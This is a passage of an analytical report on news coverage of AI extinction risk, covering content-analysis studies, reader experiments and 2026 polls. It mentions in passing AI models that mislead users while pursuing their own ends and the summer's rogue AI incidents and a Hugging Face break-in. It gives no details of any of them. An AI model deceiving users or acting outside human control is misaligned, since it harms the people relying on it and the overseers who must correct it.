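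The Washington Examiner reviewed articles by Tarbell's 2025 fellows and found that AI safety and regulation were among their most frequent topics. But it did not compare them with articles by other AI reporters, who also write about those topics a great deal. The only comparison in Tarbell's favour is an informal one by Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, who wrote on Manifund that Tarbell's reporters had usually read his papers and made far fewer factual errors than most journalists he dealt with. He was recommending a $10,000 donation to Tarbell at the time, and accurate reporting can still be slanted in its choice of subjects.

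The subjects in the Examiner's examples include chatbots that might encourage self-harm or eating disorders, deepfakes, cheating, bigotry and data centres' energy use. Nearly all of the subjects are present harms, although one, AI models that mislead users while pursuing their own ends, is closely related to fears of losing control. Tarbell's fundraising page, *Tarbell Center for AI Journalism*, lists a dozen stories that Tarbell is proud to have supported. One is about AI-engineered pandemics and several are about safety testing, but others deal with gambling, weapons and child safety, and none of their headlines mentions extinction.

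These examples make it unlikely that donors are mainly buying stories about extinction. They better fit the broader complaint that Tarbell adds to critical coverage of AI companies. A comparison of fellows with their colleagues should therefore cover how they treat the companies as well as how often they mention extinction.

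## What studies of AI news find about topics, tone and sources

Nobody has compared the work of Tarbell's fellows with that of their colleagues, but researchers have counted other things in AI news. Their counts help answer two questions that all three groups of critics argue about: how many stories concern extinction, and whom reporters quote. Extinction can hardly have crowded present harms out of the news if few stories mention it. If reporters mostly quote people from the industry, the industry's critics have a point even about stories that don't mention extinction.

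### How a content analysis works

Researchers study news coverage with a method called content analysis. They choose a sample of articles, usually by searching a news database for terms such as "artificial intelligence" within a fixed range of publication dates. They then write a coding scheme, which is a list of defined categories, and coders record which categories apply to each article, sentence or statement. The coders may be people, a computer program or both.

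Two people often read the same article differently, so researchers have several coders label the same material separately and calculate how far they agree. A common measure is Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

Coders who always agree score 1, and coders who agree no more often than they would by chance score 0. A high score means the coders applied the categories consistently, but the categories may still be poor.

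Researchers check a program by comparing its labels with human labels for a small sample of articles. Recall is the share of relevant articles that the program flags, and precision is the share of flagged articles that are relevant. Suppose that 100 articles discuss extinction and a program flags 110, of which 70 do discuss it. Its recall is 70% and its precision is about 64%. The program's total of 110 is close to the correct 100, even though it missed 30 articles and wrongly included 40.

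The choice of categories can affect a study's results more than any coding error. Two studies used the MIT AI Risk Repository, which sorts AI risks into seven domains. One domain, "AI system safety, failures and limitations", covers both a misaligned system that could kill everyone and a chatbot with weak safeguards. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) used OpenAI's GPT-4o to assign the harms reported in six countries' news to the seven domains. Of the American articles that reported a harm, 20.0% reported one in the safety, failures and limitations domain.

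Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, applied the same catalogue to the Wall Street Journal and found no topic that matched its safety domain closely enough to count. Shen used a program to sort articles into 18 topics according to which words tended to occur together, dropped four topics that had little to do with AI risk, and compared the vocabulary of the other 14 with the catalogue's definitions. Yet one of the articles Shen reviewed had the headline "A 'Godfather of AI' Remains Concerned as Ever About Human Extinction".

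Neither figure is a usable measure of extinction coverage. Shen's method could not detect a subject too rare to form its own topic. GPT-4o made no mistakes with the safety domain in a test on 300 harms, but that domain includes both extinction and chatbot errors, so even a perfect count of it would not show how much coverage is about extinction.

### How much AI news is about extinction

The best estimate comes from *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), a larger study that gave existential risk its own category. It covered 42,853 English-language articles published by 168 outlets in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024. GPT-4o classified 16,312 of them as reporting a negative effect of AI. Existential risk appeared in 7.24% of those, or about 2.8% of the whole sample.

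Among articles that reported a negative effect of AI, existential risk was the fifth most common of six kinds of risk. Societal risks, such as lost jobs and deception in elections, appeared in 50.6% of these articles, and legal and rights-related risks in 32.9%. Cognitive risks, such as relying too much on AI, appeared in 14.2%, and dangerous or abusive content in 8.3%. Environmental harm was the least common, at 1.9%.

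The ranking is only approximate. Allaham and colleagues began with twelve categories and kept only the six for which GPT-4o's recall was at least 0.7, which excluded concentrated power, among others. For some of the six, precision was only in the low to mid sixties. The existential category also included losses of control that lead to war or cyberattacks, which humanity might survive. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they identified, largely because of paywalls, so much of the paid press is missing.

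Even a large error would leave extinction a small part of AI news in this period. That undercuts Weiss-Blatt's statement that extinction risk "took over" coverage in 2023, at least if she meant the number of stories. It also weakens the distraction hypothesis as a description of what newspapers printed. Of the articles that reported a negative effect, 25.3% mentioned economic risks, 13.6% privacy and 13.0% discrimination, all well above the share for extinction. The hypothesis fits environmental harm better, because existential risk appeared almost four times as often.

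Counting articles is a limited test of whether existential risk distracts from other concerns about AI. A count gives a front-page interview with Hinton the same weight as a short item about a faulty chatbot, and it cannot show what editors would have run instead. Evidence from before ChatGPT helps a little. Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen (2026), in *Disappointment or hype?*, studied 208 articles published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence, and only five mentioned fear of massive job losses. These newspapers ran too few stories about extinction for those stories to have crowded out job losses.

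The same study gives some support to Hashim's complaint that journalists scoffed at AGI. The terms "superintelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" were almost absent from the 208 articles. When they appeared, the writers tended to criticise them as unrealistic.

Hashim's comparison with climate change looks different now that AI gets so much coverage. Simon, in *AI coverage 1, Climate coverage 0*, searched more than 1,600 English-language outlets from January 2025 to June 2026 and found AI in about 10% of stories and climate change in about 2%. If extinction still had its earlier share of AI articles, which nobody has checked, it would appear in fewer than three stories in every thousand, compared with about 20 for climate change. Whether that is too little depends on how likely extinction is, which content analysis can't determine.

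Shen found that the share of Wall Street Journal articles containing both an AI term and a risk term rose from 0.31% in 2016 to 7.70% in 2025. This mainly shows that AI has become a routine part of business news, not that warnings about AI have increased. The 139 risk terms include words such as "fear" and "crisis", which a business reporter may use about something else in the same article.

### Left-leaning and right-leaning outlets

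In the 27-country study, existential risk appeared in 9.1% of right-leaning outlets' articles about AI's negative effects, compared with 6.8% for left-leaning outlets. Allaham and colleagues took the political labels from Media Bias/Fact Check, a website that rates news sources.

The six-country study by Allaham and colleagues covers the United States in more detail, with 7,893 articles from 69 outlets. It has no separate figure for extinction. But the researchers noticed that when left-leaning outlets wrote about safety, they tended to discuss unreliable systems, such as a chatbot whose guardrails break easily, while right-leaning outlets discussed systems capable of mass harm or of ending human life.

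Right-leaning outlets also reported discrimination and toxic content more often, in 36.1% of their articles against 24.9% on the left. This category covered very different stories, so the figures don't measure concern about racial bias. Some of the right's stories were about Google's Gemini drawing America's founding fathers as people of colour, or about chatbots slanted against conservatives. The left's included stories about mortgage software that turned down applicants of colour, and about a pregnant woman whom police wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. Left-leaning outlets reported socioeconomic and environmental harm more often, in 36.7% of their articles against 25.7% on the right.

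These differences do not fit the accelerationists' account of donor influence very well. Tarbell's best-known partners, such as the Guardian and NBC News, are not on the right. If fellowships were the main reason for extinction stories, right-leaning outlets should not have run the larger share. Donor-funded campaigns could still have reached those outlets, though, and the American comparison includes only about 460 articles from them, or 5.8% of the US articles.

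### Why studies of tone seem to disagree

Some researchers find AI coverage increasingly alarmed, and others find it cautious or even favourable. Most of the disagreement comes from what they count.

Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, looked for language about danger in 5,846 articles from 18 of the most visited free English-language news sites. The articles cover the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months after it, ending on 31 May 2023. The study uses "frame" in a linguist's sense, to mean the kind of situation a word brings to mind. For example, "warn" implies a speaker and something to beware of. The share of articles with at least one danger frame rose from 37.7% before the release to 44.8% after it.

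That is a modest rise, and part of it may come from articles mentioning AI more often, which gives each one more chances to contain such a word. But danger frames also rose as a share of all frames, from 1.76% to 2.19%. The growth in coverage did much more to increase the talk of danger that a regular reader would have met. The sample has 132 articles a month before ChatGPT and 842 after, so the number with a danger frame went from about 50 a month to nearly 380.

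A danger frame can cover threats other than extinction, and even threats that AI doesn't cause, so two coders read 400 of the sentences to identify the danger in each. One found that AI was the source of the danger in 35% of them before ChatGPT and 64% after, and the other found a rise from 31% to 67.5%. Much of the increase came from specific abuses such as fraud, which shows reporters giving more space to harms that people were already suffering. Vague or very broad threats also roughly doubled, to 28% by one coder's count and 30.5% by the other's. This partly supports Weiss-Blatt's complaint about panic, because a reader can do little with an unexplained "AI risk".

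Vicsek and colleagues found that 46% of articles gave more weight to AI's benefits and 37% to its drawbacks. The most common drawback, in 53% of articles, was that AI did not work well enough. That criticism is nearly the opposite of fearing that AI will become too powerful. They also found more disappointment than hype, which they defined as grand promises about a technology, accompanied by growing coverage. This does not contradict Bode, who uses "doomsday" as his example of hype, because they were not looking for exaggerated fear.

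Results can also depend on whether people or software code the articles. Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, in *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (2025), used both to code 1,588 articles from eight newspapers in the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. The human coders found that statements about AI's everyday uses and economic effects were mostly favourable, while the software, which relied on the emotional tone of words, rated them mostly unfavourable. The two methods can differ because a favourable article, such as one praising a program that detects tumours, may contain many negative words.

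*An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024), by two researchers at the University of Málaga, builds an index of anxiety from European and American headlines. The index is based on whether the headlines present AI as autonomous, opaque and independent of humans, so a cheerful headline about a robot that works by itself might still score on it.

In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) used two language models to analyse what lesson each of 8,924 AI articles taught. The articles came from 12 outlets in North America, China, India and the Middle East, and were published between January 2022 and September 2024. North American articles were 15.1 percentage points more likely than those from the other regions to carry a cautionary lesson. The gap shrank to 5.0 points when Piper and Pearman allowed for the generally more negative tone of North American articles.

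In North America, 33.1% of AI articles were negative, compared with 40.8% of articles in which AI was not a main subject. This is evidence against the view that American reporters are especially alarmist about AI. It does not rule out panic about extinction in particular, because a few terrifying articles would barely change the overall percentage.

The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of AI coverage in the New York Times, De Volkskrant in the Netherlands and Folha de S.Paulo in Brazil from June 2020 to September 2023. João Magalhães of Manchester and Rik Smit of Groningen found that all three newspapers often compared AI to nuclear weapons or climate change. They also found a recurring assumption that AI's impact was unavoidable, though nobody knew what it would be. Magalhães thinks this served the large technology companies, and that journalists should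 have given more space to people calling for radical resistance.

His argument gives the industry's critics a stronger complaint than the one about doomsday. A company gains when readers believe they cannot stop its product, whether they expect it to cure cancer or kill them. But extinction stories do not have to encourage that belief. The pause letter and Sanders's bill both assumed governments could stop the technology.

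### Whose voices the news carries

In 2018, before ChatGPT, the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism at Oxford found that business voices dominated British coverage of AI. Its researchers called for a wider range of speakers, according to Zai and colleagues.

One study of AI news covers November 2020 to November 2022. Eleven coders recorded who offered each interpretation of AI in the articles, for example as a help in daily life or a threat to jobs. Journalists offered 62.6% of the 6,841 interpretations, people from business 13.4%, scientists 11.5% and politicians only 3.2%. Among speakers who weren't journalists, people from business were the largest group, with about 36% of the interpretations, followed by scientists with about 31%.

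The software put politicians at 32.8% and journalists at only 14.6%. It searched for named people and organisations that were the subject of a sentence, whether or not they were giving an opinion. The human coding is the better guide here because the software could count a president whom an article merely mentions, but would rarely count the reporter who wrote it, since reporters almost never name themselves.

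Business sources look more dominant in the three American dailies that Vicsek and colleagues studied. Someone from a company appeared in 155 of the 208 articles (75%). Experts without a company connection appeared in 64%, politicians or officials in 17% and activists in 4%. These figures are higher partly because they are shares of articles, and one article can quote several kinds of people. Nearly half the articles also came from The Wall Street Journal, which covers business more than the other two papers.

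Vicsek and colleagues also checked whether the people quoted had a stake in the product or project under discussion. They counted as having a stake both company staff and university researchers who were describing their own work.

| Sources in the article | Articles | Mainly about benefits | Mainly about costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people invested in the product | 52 | 71% | 21% |
| Invested people and others | 115 | 46% | 32% |
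| No invested people | 41 | 12% | 71% |

This is the strongest evidence for the complaint that companies shape their press coverage, but it does not prove that the sources caused the tone. A reporter covering a useful new product will call its maker, and a reporter investigating a scandal will look for critics. Some reporters also supplied the criticism themselves. Among articles that quoted only invested people, 38% in the New York Times were mainly about costs, compared with 7% in the Wall Street Journal.

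The favourable articles promoted AI's benefits and hardly mentioned extinction. The count by Zai and colleagues more directly tests the claim that the industry uses fear to sell AI. Only 277 of the 6,841 interpretations they coded, about 4%, were apocalyptic, such as predictions that AI would take power from humans or cause humanity's downfall. Journalists supplied 175 of these and people from business 21. People from business also supplied 144 interpretations that described AI in euphoric terms. Business leaders therefore made little use of fear of extinction in these newspapers before ChatGPT, whether or not it later became a sales pitch.

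None of these studies has a category for AI safety advocates. Hinton would count as a scientist and Altman as a business leader, although both signed the extinction statement. Yudkowsky might count as an expert or as a member of an interest group, depending on the coder. The studies therefore cannot be used to test the accelerationists' claim that people funded by safety donors have too much standing. Interest groups and ordinary citizens together supplied only about 2% of the interpretations in Zai and colleagues' sample, but the sample ends before the campaigns of 2023.

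Ryazanov and colleagues found that after ChatGPT's release, AI news referred more often to executives, political leaders and other people in charge, and contained more quotes and other reported speech. They also cite research on three decades of British and American coverage, in which the ten most-cited AI scholars received 70% of the space given to AI scholars. Readers who see alarmed or reassuring experts quoted in several articles may therefore be hearing from the same few people.

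### No sample reaches September 2026

All the studies that measure how often extinction appears in the news use data that ends by October 2024. More recent counts measure other things, and none includes the Hugging Face break-in or Coxon's resignation. *Perceptions of AI* (2026), by the media-monitoring company CARMA, covers 6,006 articles from 500 outlets but stops in June.

| Study | Period | Outlets | Articles | What it measured |
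|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicsek and colleagues | July 2021–June 2022 | 3 US dailies | 208 | Benefits, costs, hype and sources |
| Zai and colleagues | November 2020–November 2022 | 8 newspapers, 4 countries | 1,588 | Speakers and their interpretations |
| Ryazanov and colleagues | May 2022–May 2023 | 18 free news sites | 5,846 | Language about danger |
| Piper and Pearman | January 2022–September 2024 | 12 outlets, 4 regions | 8,924 | Lessons and tone |
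| Allaham and colleagues, 27 countries | January 2022–October 2024 | 168 | 42,853 | Kinds of risk, including existential |
| Allaham and colleagues, 6 countries | January 2022–October 2024 | 115 | 31,252 | Kinds of risk, by country and politics |
| Shen | January 2016–December 2025 | Wall Street Journal | 7,787 | Articles with AI and risk terms |
| Simon | January 2025–June 2026 | More than 1,600 | Not reported | Share of stories mentioning AI |
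| CARMA | January–June 2026 | 500 | 6,006 | Framing and sentiment |

An average over many months can obscure a short peak in coverage. If extinction filled 40% of AI stories in one month of the 27-country study and 4% in each of the other 33, the average would be only about 5%, assuming the same number of stories each month. The spring of 2023 may have had such a peak, and September 2026 very probably did. Axios described that month's reaction as an "online panic", but views on X are weak evidence of what newspapers printed.

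Bode's charge that the press spent weeks on doomsday therefore remains untested as a claim about the amount of coverage, as does the opposite claim that the press ignores extinction. To test either, researchers could take the same outlets from August to October 2026, count coverage of extinction separately from coverage of other safety problems, and record whether each article presented extinction as imminent, possible or far-fetched.

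## What extinction stories do to readers' beliefs and priorities

Nature's editors and many other critics of the AI industry support the distraction hypothesis, which holds that people who read about extinction will care less about the harm AI already does. Campaigners who publicise the risk of extinction hope that readers will believe it and demand action. Researchers have tested for both effects, usually by showing people headlines or articles and then asking them questions.

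### Extinction headlines and concern about present harms

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the distraction hypothesis in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in total. They preregistered all three, recording their hypotheses in advance so that they could not change them to fit the results.

The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. All the participants came from Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and nobody took part twice.

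Hoes and Gilardi divided the participants into four groups. One read five headlines about existential threats from AI, each with the opening lines of a story. Another read five about immediate dangers, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times, so that participants would react to the subject rather than to an outlet's tone or politics.

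Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits. In the first experiment they rated AI's "capability", meaning how likely it was to cause a problem or be able to cause one. Hoes and Gilardi later decided that this question mixed two ideas, so they added separate questions about how likely each outcome was within ten years and how significant its impact would be. The table shows how the extinction headlines changed the average ratings.

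| What participants rated | Experiment | Scale | Change | Adjusted P value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm | First | 1–5 | +0.28 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.25 | 0.01 |
| Capability to cause existential harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.31 | 0.25 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | Below 0.01 |
| Capability to cause immediate harm | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
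| Capability to cause immediate harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact of immediate harm | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A P value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the headlines had no effect. Researchers adjust it when they test many hypotheses, because some tests will give striking results by chance. Hoes and Gilardi had preregistered 69 hypotheses.

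The extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's ability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Six of the seven estimates for immediate harm also went up, although only one of those rises is statistically clear. If people had a fixed amount of worry to share out, their ratings of immediate harm should have fallen.

The exception is impact in the second experiment. Participants who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a result that narrowly missed the usual significance threshold of 0.05. Reading about extinction may make harms such as deepfakes seem trivial by comparison. But the drop did not recur in the third experiment, which was the largest. The unadjusted P value there was 0.45, which implies a 95% interval of roughly −0.2 to +0.4 points, so a fall as large as 0.42 is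 unlikely.

In the third experiment, participants thought AI was more able and more likely to cause immediate harm than existential harm, but they rated the impact of the two as about equal. Extinction would be worse than any number of biased decisions, so some participants may not have taken the question literally.

These experiments are weak evidence about newsrooms and legislatures, where the distraction hypothesis could be true even if it is false for readers. Participants could give every risk a high rating, but an editor who puts extinction on the front page has to move another story inside, and a senator who spends an hour at Sanders's briefing can't spend that hour on facial recognition. Participants also saw only five headlines on one occasion, while people who followed the news in September 2026 heard about Coxon for weeks.

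### Searches, grants and laws in 2023

Some evidence from 2023 suggests that institutions were attending to AI's present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI that October dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. Joy Buolamwini, who founded the Algorithmic Justice League to campaign against biased AI, called it "quite comprehensive". Members of Congress introduced bills on deepfakes, workers' rights and interference in elections. The Bletchley summit was an exception, though its organisers said they were leaving present harms to other bodies.

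Grants for work on AI's present harms did not stop either. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $1.33 million over three years, compared with a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years. In November ten American philanthropies announced more than $200 million for work on AI's current harms. Foundations can take months to approve a grant, so they may have begun considering some of these before the spring.

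Google searches are a rougher measure of public attention. One analyst built a statistical model to estimate how interest in existential risk affected searches for 14 other topics, including algorithmic bias and several critics of the industry. For ten of the topics, the estimated effect was indistinguishable from zero. Searches for the Algorithmic Justice League and for Emily Bender, who has called theoretical harms a distraction, seemed to rise with interest in extinction.

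Searches for "AI ethics" seemed to fall slightly, by 0.1 standard deviations, and searches for copyright by 0.3. A standard deviation is the typical size of a topic's ups and downs. Copyright searches rose during 2023, so the estimated fall means only that, according to the model, they would have risen further if people had been less interested in extinction.

Even that is doubtful, because the model assumes that general interest in AI is the only thing affecting both extinction searches and copyright searches. A new lawsuit over training data could break that assumption if it were filed in a week when extinction was out of the news. The analyst acknowledged that the model was inaccurate and called the evidence weak.

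More recent polls are consistent with the experiments. Extinction stories are supposed to crowd out concern about present harms such as job losses, but fear for jobs has grown while extinction has been in the news. According to the Quinnipiac University Poll (2026), the share of Americans who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 56% in April 2025 to 70% in March 2026. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reported that 27% of workers worried that technology could make their jobs obsolete, up seven percentage points from a year earlier. Extinction stories have clearly not crowded out these fears, though the fears might have grown even faster without the stories.

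### Before-and-after tests

The Existential Risk Observatory, a nonprofit that wants the public to know about the danger, has tested whether news reports change people's minds. In April 2023 it asked 350 Americans to name the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century, estimate the chance that AI would do so, and rate their concern from 0 to 10. Each person then read or watched one of seven news items (50 people per item) and answered the same questions again.

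Yudkowsky's TIME essay raised the average estimate by 11 percentage points, the largest increase of the seven. After an item from The Economist, 52% of participants named AI for the first time or moved it up their list. For two Fox News items, the figure was about 30%. Average concern rose by 0.7 to 1.5 points. In an earlier round, in December 2022, the average estimate among 500 American and Dutch participants rose from 13.5% to 20.3%.

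These increases are probably too large, because the Observatory had no control group. Having other people read about something else and answer the questions twice would have shown how much the test itself changes answers. Participants who have just watched a report about AI and extinction can guess what the researchers hope to hear, and they will also have AI in mind when they write their second list.

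The Observatory makes this worse by reporting the share of people whose awareness rose without subtracting the share whose awareness fell. Suppose one participant in ten changes their list at random, half adding AI and half dropping it. The Observatory would report that 5% had become more aware, although overall awareness had not changed.

The Observatory suggested that trusted outlets are more persuasive, since more than 80% of participants expressed some trust in The Economist, CNBC, CNN and Time, compared with about 58% for Fox News. But with only 50 people for each item, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between 52% and 30% is roughly 3 to 41 points. The items also differed in their content and interviewees.

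*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a survey of the audience at a talk and discussion at Harvard. Their median estimate of existential risk, if companies develop advanced AI unimpeded, rose from 50% to 70%. Afterwards, 96% of respondents agreed that the risk should be a global priority. The increase was too large to put down to chance, but it could partly reflect politeness towards the speaker. The audience had also chosen to spend an evening on the subject, so their responses may not be typical of the public. Those who already knew the most about it changed their estimates least, which is consistent with the others having learned something.

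Hoes and Gilardi did have a control group, and they found smaller effects. Their extinction headlines moved ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about 7% of the five-point scale and about 3% of the ten-point scale. The Observatory's increases in concern were between 7% and 15% of its scale. Some of the difference may be real, because a whole article should persuade people more than a headline.

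### How many people think of AI when asked about extinction

Since 2022, the Existential Risk Observatory has repeatedly asked people in the US to name the three most likely causes of extinction. The question does not mention AI, and the Observatory counts anyone who names AI, robots or computers as aware of the risk. Its *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* reports awareness of 7% in December 2022, 12% in April 2023, 15% in April 2024, 24% in December 2025 and 34% in August 2026.

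With 300 people in each of the last two surveys, the standard error of the difference between 24% and 34% is:

√(0.24 × 0.76 ÷ 300 + 0.34 × 0.66 ÷ 300) ≈ 0.037, or 3.7 percentage points

A 95% interval extends about twice that far in each direction, so the true rise was probably between 3 and 17 points. Awareness almost certainly rose among the kind of people who take these surveys. The Observatory also says that awareness is rising faster, though it calls this more speculative. Awareness rose 9 points in the 20 months before December 2025 and 10 points in the next eight months, but with samples this small, the change of pace could easily be chance.

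The calculation assumes a random sample of Americans, but the participants were volunteers on Prolific. People who take paid online surveys may follow technology news more closely than other Americans do. If that bias stayed constant, the trend would still be informative. The Observatory itself does not consider the 34% very meaningful on its own, since some participants did not take every question seriously.

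Because participants have to list three events, someone who considers extinction by AI very unlikely may still put it third, after nuclear war and an asteroid. The Observatory's suggested explanation is that AI progress sped up and the summer's rogue AI incidents got a great deal of media attention. The survey cannot separate the effect of these events from the effect of their coverage.

General unease about AI followed a different course. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* (2026) shows that the share of adults who were more concerned than excited about AI rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. It was still 52% in June 2026, a month before OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in. Between 2023 and June 2026, the share of the Observatory's participants who named AI as a possible cause of extinction doubled. Some people may have attached a more specific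 fear to an unease they already felt.

### Fear, hope and concrete harms

In an early experiment with a control group, Obozintsev (*From Skynet to Siri*, 2018) gave 176 students different versions of a news article about software that recognises emotions. A version warning about the software's dangers did not make them worry more about AI, including about whether intelligent machines might threaten the human race. But the article was about privacy and prying employers, and with only about 44 readers per version, the experiment could have detected only a large effect.

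For a master's dissertation at the University of Oxford, Johanna ran a better test with 1,200 Americans. A control group read no article. The other three groups each read a different article explaining that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe through misuse or loss of control. One article focused on the danger, one described promising efforts to reduce it, and one moved from fear to hope.

The frightening article raised readers' estimates of the risk the most. On a seven-point scale, 9% of its readers chose "extremely high", compared with 2% of the control group. It also produced the largest increase in support for a six-month pause in some AI development. All three articles increased support for a federal agency to regulate AI. Average support was highest among readers of the hopeful one, though the differences between the three could be due to chance. Readers of the frightening and hopeful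 articles were also somewhat more likely to say they would look for information or talk about the risks.

The hopeful article may have worked because readers found it more credible and came away thinking that regulation could succeed. That would support Forlini's complaint about stories that frighten readers and give them nothing to do. But Johanna measured those beliefs rather than assigning them at random, so people who already favoured regulation may have been readier to think it would work. The study used only one article of each kind, so some other difference between them could explain the results. Johanna also warned that the dissertation tested too many things without firm hypotheses.

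Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigners who want a mass movement should talk less about extinction and more about jobs and children. They take the extinction risk seriously, so their advice is about tactics. In October 2025 they tested 18 short messages, three on each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. Each person answered 15 questions, picking the most and least compelling of four randomly chosen messages each time.

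Messages about jobs scored highest on average, followed by those about children. Messages about extinction came last overall, and last or second-last in most demographic groups, though 18- to 24-year-olds put them fourth of six. Trippenbach and colleagues also note that Google searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low even after the 2023 statement. By contrast, they note, searches for AI regulation rose in August 2025 after news reports about suicides linked to chatbots.

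Their method makes people choose between messages, so it is better than a rating scale for finding out what people care about most. But it measures only relative appeal, and a message that comes last of six can still persuade people. Three sentences are also a small sample of what a campaigner might say about extinction. One badly received sentence about an AI therapist lowered the score of the whole mental health theme, and the same could have happened to extinction. Choosing a message in a survey is also much easier than signing a petition or calling a senator.

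Trippenbach and colleagues do not contradict the Oxford experiment, because the two studies measured different things. A frightening article can convince someone that the risk of extinction is high, but that person may still be more willing to act over a child's chatbot or a parent's job. Trippenbach and colleagues' psychological explanations are more speculative. They say that people avoid reminders of death, underestimate exponential growth and pay less attention to dangers outside their own experience, but concede that they have no direct evidence that any of this happens with AI.

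They hope that anger about present harms will produce laws that also reduce catastrophic risk. After a suicide linked to a chatbot, for instance, legislators might require independent audits and safety tests before release, which would also apply to far more dangerous systems. They admit that legislators might stop at age limits. But if their hope is justified, the distraction hypothesis is wrong about how the two kinds of risk are related, because work on one would help with the other.

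People may support AI regulation even if they don't fear a catastrophe. Engagious' *AI message testing August 2026* (2026) reported that participants supported six policies, including a compulsory "kill switch" and tighter export controls on AI chips, whether or not they worried about catastrophic risks. Liberals found it fairly convincing when Engagious cited warnings from Musk, Altman and Amodei, but conservatives did not.

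A similar gap has opened in national polls. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% in 2023 to 61% in September 2026, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The amount of coverage probably does not explain this, since right-leaning outlets gave existential risk a slightly larger share of their stories about AI's harms, at least until October 2024. Conservatives may be discounting the warnings because of who gives them, or following politicians such as President Trump, who calls the danger a hoax.

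### What the polls of autumn 2026 asked

Polls on AI risk can look contradictory when their questions differ. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) came out on 30 September, three weeks after Coxon resigned. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reported an AP-NORC survey of 2,140 adults from the same month. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) described a poll of 3,008 registered voters that The Argument had commissioned before the summer's events. YouGov's *Vast majorities of Democrats and Republicans are concerned about technology's effect* dates from March.

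| What people said | Share | Date in 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| They are concerned that future AI could potentially threaten human survival | 73% | September | Quinnipiac University Poll |
| AI is developing too quickly | 64% | September | Labow |
| They are concerned that a technology will cause the end of the human race | 41% | March | YouGov |
| Humanity is likely to go extinct because of AI | 27% | May–June | Jain |
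| AI is one of their top two issues | 6% | May–June | Jain |

Someone who thinks extinction is very unlikely can still be concerned that AI "could potentially" threaten human survival. Asking people how concerned they are also hints that there is something to be concerned about. The summer's events may explain some of the difference between the March and September figures, but the wording of the questions also affects the answers. Even among liberals, YouGov's September figure was 61%, compared with 73% for all adults in the Quinnipiac University Poll.

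Questions about importance have a similar problem. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reported that about eight in ten adults in the AP-NORC survey thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers. This is more evidence that people can worry about both, but respondents did not have to choose between them.

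AI ranks lower when people have to choose between issues. In Jain's poll, 25% of voters thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two issues. That is more than nine in ten of those who thought it likely. The events of the summer and September do not seem to have made AI one of voters' main concerns. Saad (2026), in *The Issues Voters Say Matter Most This Midterm*, reported in late October that the economy, healthcare and the Iran war were voters' top priorities. YouGov's *Inflation hits a new high as Americans' top issue* (2026) came out the same month.

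Extinction stories therefore seem to have changed what people believe about AI more than how high they rank it as an issue, which is nearly the reverse of agenda setting. A voter can reasonably fear extinction and still put inflation first, particularly if no candidate seems able to act on AI. In the AP-NORC survey, 39% of adults trusted neither party to handle AI well.

People can rank an issue low and still want action on it. In Quinnipiac University Poll's September survey, 86% supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if that slowed development. Given four options for the pace of development, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose stopping until someone can evaluate the safety of powerful systems. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans preferred slowing AI development to stopping it.

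People often have in mind the misuse of AI by humans rather than the rogue AI in headlines. In Quinnipiac's poll, 52% of respondents said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% said they worried more about AI agents acting on their own. A story about AI-assisted bioweapons would fit the more common fear better than a story about superintelligence would.

Jain thinks opinion could change quickly if people start to see harm from AI in their own lives. He compares AI to abortion, where polls did not show how badly the end of Roe v. Wade would hurt Republicans until the Supreme Court overturned it. The Hugging Face break-in did not affect most people's lives in that way, which may be why it did little to change voters' priorities.

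## Whether books about AI risk have changed policy

Extinction stories have not made AI a priority for most voters, but a book can change policy by persuading a few legislators or their staff. Authors and publishers tend to claim influence as soon as somebody powerful recommends a book. A stricter test has five steps:

1. An official read the book.
2. The official cited it.
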